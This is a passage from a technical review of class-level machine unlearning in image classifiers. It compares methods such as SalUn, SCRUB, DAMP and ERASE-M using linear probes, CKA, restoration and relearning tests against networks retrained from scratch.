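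They call this an illusion of unlearning, but the description fits some methods better than others. The probe did worse with NegGrad+ and SVD than on a retrained network, so these methods changed the features a good deal. It also scored slightly lower with SCRUB than on the retrained network, but the difference was smaller than the spread between classes.

### How the head hides a class

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between output and probe to neural collapse. In neural collapse, the features of each class cluster around their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's weight vector in the head points in the same direction as its mean.

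With three classes, the class means lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If they have length 1 and the head uses them as its weights, a typical dog image scores 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for both "cat" and "ship". Unlearning could then replace the dog weights with −0.5 times the dog mean and add 0.3 times the dog mean to the cat and ship weights.

| Image | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Score for "ship" |
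|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Cat | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.65 |

The network can no longer classify a typical dog as "dog", but it still classifies cats and ships correctly. Its dog features are unchanged, so restoring the head's old weights would let it recognise dogs as well as before.

Gao and colleagues prove that raising the loss on one class has this effect on a collapsed network if the class means stay fixed and a penalty limits the size of the weights. The weights become

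w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k for the forgotten class k, and

w_i proportional to αμ_i + βμ_k for each retained class i,

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, too, the weight vector of the forgotten class turned away from its class mean, while the retained classes stayed largely aligned.

The proof assumes fixed features, so it shows that changing the head is enough to produce zero accuracy, but not that unlearning methods change only the head. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the methods again with the extractor frozen. Random labels still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, and accuracy on the other classes rose slightly to 93.4%. Fine-tuning worked better with the extractor frozen, leaving zero accuracy on the forgotten class, compared with 47.7% when it could change the whole network. The main exception was SVD, which failed to remove three classes at once whether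 or not the extractor was frozen.

*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that shifting a single number, the constant that the head adds to one class's score, can make the network appear to forget that class. Anyone who has the head can then identify the removed class by its abnormal constant.

SalUn updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, compared this with updating the same number of randomly chosen weights and with no restriction, and found that the forgotten class was equally recoverable from the features in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient was in the last layers before any selection, so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network.

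Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the head to force the changes into earlier layers. The network stopped predicting the class, but a linear classifier could still separate it. This suggests that the objective matters more than where the network changes. Random labels penalise a correct output, and the network can avoid that penalty without making the class's features resemble those of other classes. The result is a reason to use losses that act on the features, as SURE's does, although the experiment didn't test one.

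### A retrained network also recognises the class

The probe's 77.4% score on the retrained network complicates all of these findings. That network never trained on the forgotten class, so the score can't be due to leftover influence from that class. A network that learns to tell cats, horses and deer apart acquires features that also help identify dogs.

Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, found the same across images and three-dimensional shapes. Across 21 settings, a probe recognised an average of 78.4% of test examples from the forgotten classes with retrained networks and 80.1% with the originals. In 12 of those settings, retraining changed only a head on top of a frozen network, so the features were identical. The average difference in the other nine must therefore be about 3.9 points, which is still small. The probe could not reach this accuracy by itself. In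 one CIFAR-100 experiment, it scored 4.6% on a network with random weights and 75.5% on a retrained one. The more accurate the original network was, the better a probe could recognise the forgotten classes after retraining.

Transfer may not explain the whole score. When Gao and colleagues removed one class of CIFAR-100, the probe recognised it 85.2% of the time with the retrained network but only 75.0% with the original, which had trained on it. This is likely because the probe is trained on the same images as the retrained network. The features of those images form tight clusters, while those of the missing class are more scattered. The probe can therefore learn to predict the missing class whenever an image fits no cluster. This would also cause mistakes on unfamiliar images of the retained classes, and accuracy on them did fall, from 76.0% at the output to 74.1% with the probe. Training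 the probe on images of every class that were not used to train the network would remove this effect.

On CIFAR-10, only the 15-point difference between 92.5% and the retrained network's 77.4% is therefore evidence of leftover influence after random labels. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored 79.0% after random labels, below the retrained network's 85.2%, so it provides no such evidence. Habbati and colleagues found a similar contrast with a test based on class prototypes. Recovery was about 52 points above the retrained network's on CIFAR-10 but close to it on CIFAR-100.

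The right probe score depends on the purpose of unlearning. If someone withdraws consent for the use of their data, or a court finds that a company had no right to use it, the aim is to undo the data's influence, so the features should resemble those of a network retrained without it. By this standard, a probe score well below 77% on CIFAR-10 is as much an error as one well above it.

Sometimes the goal of unlearning is to remove an ability. Cai and colleagues describe a service that deletes a person's data on request but still supplies face features to its customers. A customer with photographs of that person could train a classifier on those features to recognise them. Retraining the network without the person's data wouldn't prevent this, because good face features distinguish even people the network has never seen. The features should therefore contain less information about the person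 than a retrained network's would, and the test should compare the classifier's accuracy with chance.

No network can meet both standards when a retrained network still separates the class well. Unlearning can also harm privacy if it removes more than retraining would, since a network that is unusually bad at recognising one person reveals that somebody asked for that person's removal.

### Similarity to a retrained network

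A probe score is a single number, and two networks can have the same score with very different features. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Le and colleagues used in their comparison with SURE, compares all the features at once. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* applied CKA to much larger removals than those in the CIFAR experiments, removing 100 random classes of the 1,000 in ImageNet. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50. Pseudo-labelling trains the network to assign each forget image to the retained class that the original network gave the highest probability. DUCK moves each forget image's features towards the nearest wrong class centre. The last two columns use Office-Home, a separate collection of pictures of everyday objects. The nearest-neighbour column shows how well the features classify those objects.

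| Network | Removed classes, test accuracy | Retained classes, test accuracy | CKA with retrained network | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 0.90 | 80.3% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 75.6% | 1.00 | 77.3% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 0.92 | 80.3% |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.5% | 0.91 | 79.8% |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 65.7% | 0.69 | 74.7% |
| SalUn | 9.3% | 19.1% | 0.10 | 38.5% |
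| Random labels | 5.5% | 13.0% | 0.06 | 44.0% |

The methods failed in two ways. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK nearly matched retraining in accuracy but hardly changed the features. Similarity to the retrained network's features rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. SalUn and random labels, which had worked well on CIFAR-10, ruined the features for every purpose. All the methods left the features more similar to the original network's than to the retrained one's.

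That last comparison is less damning than it seems, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights and so inherits peculiarities that any separately trained network would lack. The retrained network scores 1.00 because it is compared with itself. A second network retrained with a different random seed would score lower, and without that score it isn't clear how much of the remaining distance is due to the removed classes.

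Random removals also leave little room for improvement, because the network learns much the same features from other classes. The harder version removes the classes most similar to those in the test collection. As the number of classes removed this way rose from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling and DUCK kept their good accuracy scores but fell further behind on the combined score for features. CKA takes seconds to compute once a retrained network exists, but it is too coarse to detect the removal of single images.

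### Why matching features matters later

Even if an unlearned network gives exactly the same outputs as a retrained one, the two can diverge as soon as someone trains them further. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, show this for a single training step that changes only the head. Suppose the step uses image x₁, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the scores for that image. With learning rate η, the scores for any other image x change by

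−η (φ(x₁) · φ(x)) g.

Training on one image changes a network's scores for another by an amount that depends on the inner product of their features. If two dog photographs have an inner product of 0.9 in one network and 0.1 in another, training on the first photograph changes the scores for the second nine times as much in the first network. Two networks can therefore give the same scores for every image before retraining and still relearn dogs at very different speeds. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares these inner products.

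Dolgova and colleagues compared groups of 20 networks to avoid mistaking random variation for a difference in features. They looked for response patterns that recurred among retrained networks and measured how much of this structure was missing after unlearning. They removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, then trained a new head to identify flower species.

| Network | Retrained features missing | Accuracy on flowers |
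|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence Unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation Unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Methods that lost more of the retrained features generally did worse on flowers. When Dolgova and colleagues put the missing features back into the SalUn networks, most of the lost accuracy returned, but adding random features didn't have the same effect. This is good evidence that the missing features caused much of the loss.

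The original network scores nearly as well as the retrained one in this table, so a method can score well without unlearning anything. Dolgova and colleagues therefore also count features that unlearned networks have and retrained ones lack. On images from the forget set, none of the eight methods came close to retraining by this two-sided measure.

The original network never had some of the missing features. Dolgova and colleagues give a mathematical example in which most of the data follows a useful pattern, but a small group follows the reverse, with signals scaled so that the two cancel. A network trained on all the data ignores the pattern and relies on a simpler shortcut. A network retrained without the small group, however small, learns the pattern, and the shortcut becomes unimportant. The example is contrived, but it proves that erasing information is not always enough to match retraining.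 SURE's discriminator could not make a network learn such a pattern, so any improvement would have to come from the loss on the retain set.

### Removing a class from several layers

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, try to come closer to a retrained network by editing the weights throughout the network. Their method, DAMP, divides the network into five stages. At each stage, it computes the average activation of every class and takes the part of the forgotten class's average that no combination of the other averages can reproduce. If q is the direction of that part, scaled to length 1, the weights W that receive the activations become

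W′ = W(I − α q qᵀ).

This reduces the next layer's response to the direction q by a share α. To protect early layers, which every class relies on, the method sets

α = max(0, 2a − 1) × ℓ/5,

where ℓ is the number of the stage and a is the accuracy of a linear classifier that tells the forgotten class from the others at that stage. If a is 90% at the second stage, α is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

DAMP needs no training by gradient descent. After it removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, accuracy was zero on that class and 86.2% on the others, compared with 86.0% after retraining. Hatami and colleagues also report that DAMP left the relations between classes in the network's features closer to a retrained network's than several other methods did. It did much worse on one harder task, removing 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet from a five-layer network, where accuracy on the remaining classes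 was 34.7%, compared with 54.7% after retraining.

The edit at the last stage, where α can be largest, changes the weights of the head, so it does not affect the features. The method removes only one direction for each class at each stage, but a class may also differ from the others in its spread or shape. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that they represent each class mainly by its average and assume that the classes are mostly linearly separable.

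### Leaving less information than retraining

Gao and colleagues propose a way to stop the head from masking class information that remains in the features. Before each epoch, their method computes the mean feature vector of every class, subtracts the overall mean, scales the result to length 1, and uses it as that class's weights in the head. The head then stays frozen while an ordinary unlearning method trains the extractor. Because the head's weights follow the class means, the network can't forget a class by changing the head alone and has to change the features. The method adds one pass through the data per epoch.

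The next table shows the effect of these class-mean heads when one class of CIFAR-10 is removed. For comparison, the probe scores 77.4% on a retrained network.

| Base method | Probe, ordinary head | Probe, class-mean head | Output on forgotten class, class-mean head | Output on retained classes, class-mean head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.5% | 85.7% | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 84.7% | 78.1% | 94.3% |
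| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 68.0% | 54.5% | 91.9% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 60.7% | 33.8% | 92.5% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 31.2% | 12.9% | 91.8% |

With UNSIR, a probe recognised the forgotten class only 31% of the time, far less often than with a retrained network, and accuracy on the other classes was about three points below retraining. The benefit varied widely between methods. With random labels and SalUn, the probe still did better than on a retrained network, and the network itself continued to recognise most images of the forgotten class. NegGrad+ gained nothing from the new head on this task. Gao and colleagues write that their methods consistently leave less information than retraining, which is true of their single-class results on CIFAR-100 but not of these results.

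Cai and colleagues get much lower scores by replacing the features before a service releases them. Their method, ERASE-M, uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of each class, which the service stores before any deletion request. It assigns each image of a forgotten class c to a randomly chosen retained class k. In its basic form, leaving out some smaller adjustments, the feature vector z becomes

μ_k + Γ(z − μ_c), where ΓΣ_cΓ = Σ_k.

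If the features were single numbers, Γ would be the retained class's standard deviation divided by the forgotten class's. For example, if the forgotten class has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and the retained class has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, then a feature z = 6 becomes 2. The new features have the same mean and spread as the retained class's, so a new classifier has little to use to tell the two classes apart.

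Averaged over the 21 settings, a linear probe recognised 0.04% of the forgotten examples and a small neural network 0.09%. After LEACE, the linear erasure formula, they recognised 22.8% and 71.0%. Cai and colleagues' probe still recognised 75 to 80% of forgotten CIFAR-100 images after the projection variant of POUR, which Le and colleagues proposed.

Forgotten images can still be distinguishable from retained ones even when a probe can't identify their class. ERASE, a simpler version of ERASE-M that predicts the retained classes' statistics instead of storing them, also reduced the probe's accuracy to almost zero. But with 20 classes of CIFAR-100 removed, a detector trained to tell forgotten classes from retained ones had an AUC of 90% for ERASE, compared with 50%, or chance, for ERASE-M. Both versions leave the network's weights unchanged, so they protect only a model that stays on the service's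 own computers.

### Restoring and relearning a class

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, test whether a forgotten class returns when they put the original network's features back. They use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that respond to one class, then replace each of them in the unlearned network with

h_unlearned + 10 × (h_original − h_unlearned).

The CIFAR-10 test used a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection, with birds as the class to be forgotten. After the replacement at the ninth layer, a network unlearned with random labels recognised every bird, and one unlearned with SalUn recognised 73% of them. A network retrained from the pretrained version on data without birds recognised 99.6%.

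Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class, and that even retraining leaves features inherited from pretraining. This is plausible, but their test is weak evidence for it because it puts the missing information back into the network. A factor of 1 would copy the original feature exactly. With a factor of 10, a feature that is 0 in the unlearned network and 1 in the original becomes 10, a value that neither network may ever produce. The retrained network had no bird images from which to learn the answer "bird", so its near-perfect score may be largely due to these extreme values.

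A low score is also ambiguous. EU-K, which resets the last layers and retrains them on the retained images, scored 0% at every layer tested. Jang and colleagues count this as deletion, but layers trained from scratch may be unable to use the inserted features even if earlier layers still compute them.

Relearning tests train the network on new examples to see whether it recovers what it forgot. In image classifiers, as in language models, a little training can restore much of it. Images from forgotten classes often still cluster together in the network's features, and *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes an attack that uses these clusters to restore the original accuracy quickly. It needs only a handful of images, which an attacker could easily find elsewhere. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) uses no real images. It generates artificial inputs about which the network is uncertain,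 labels them as the forgotten class, and trains the network briefly on them. If the network then recognises real images of the class, its features must still have been able to separate them from other classes.

Neither result proves that the network retains information from its training data, since a retrained network could also learn the class quickly from features it acquired elsewhere. *Source-Free Class Relearning* makes this point about its own score. A relearning test therefore needs the same control as a probe, with the retrained network receiving the same new examples. Dolgova and colleagues included this control when they trained new heads on the retain set and half of the forget set. The networks whose features differed most from those of the retrained networks generally also differed most from them in accuracy on the forget set, which was too high for some and too low for others.

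### Networks trained against a discriminator

None of the probe and restoration experiments by Gao, Cai, Hatami, Habbati, Jang and their colleagues included SURE or any other network trained against a discriminator. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* and the paper by Dolgova and colleagues both cite SURE but don't test it. The closest evidence is Le and colleagues' CKA comparison, in which SURE's features for a forgotten class were somewhat closer to the original network's than a retrained network's were.

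If SURE removes a whole class and the held-out images show that same class, a probe would probably still recognise it, because nothing in the discriminator's loss breaks up the class's cluster. Held-out images from other classes would push the forgotten features in among those classes, much as ERASE-M does. But a new classifier might still pick out the forgotten features even if the discriminator can't, just as a new classifier could still detect the attributes that Elazar and Goldberg tried to remove from tweets.

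When the forget set is scattered images or part of a class, a better test than probing for the class is to train several new classifiers on the frozen features to tell forget images from held-out images that SURE didn't use. A class probe is unsuitable because a network retrained without the forget images would still recognise the class. If unlearning worked, the new classifiers' accuracy on images they weren't trained on should match that of classifiers trained the same way on the retrained network's features.
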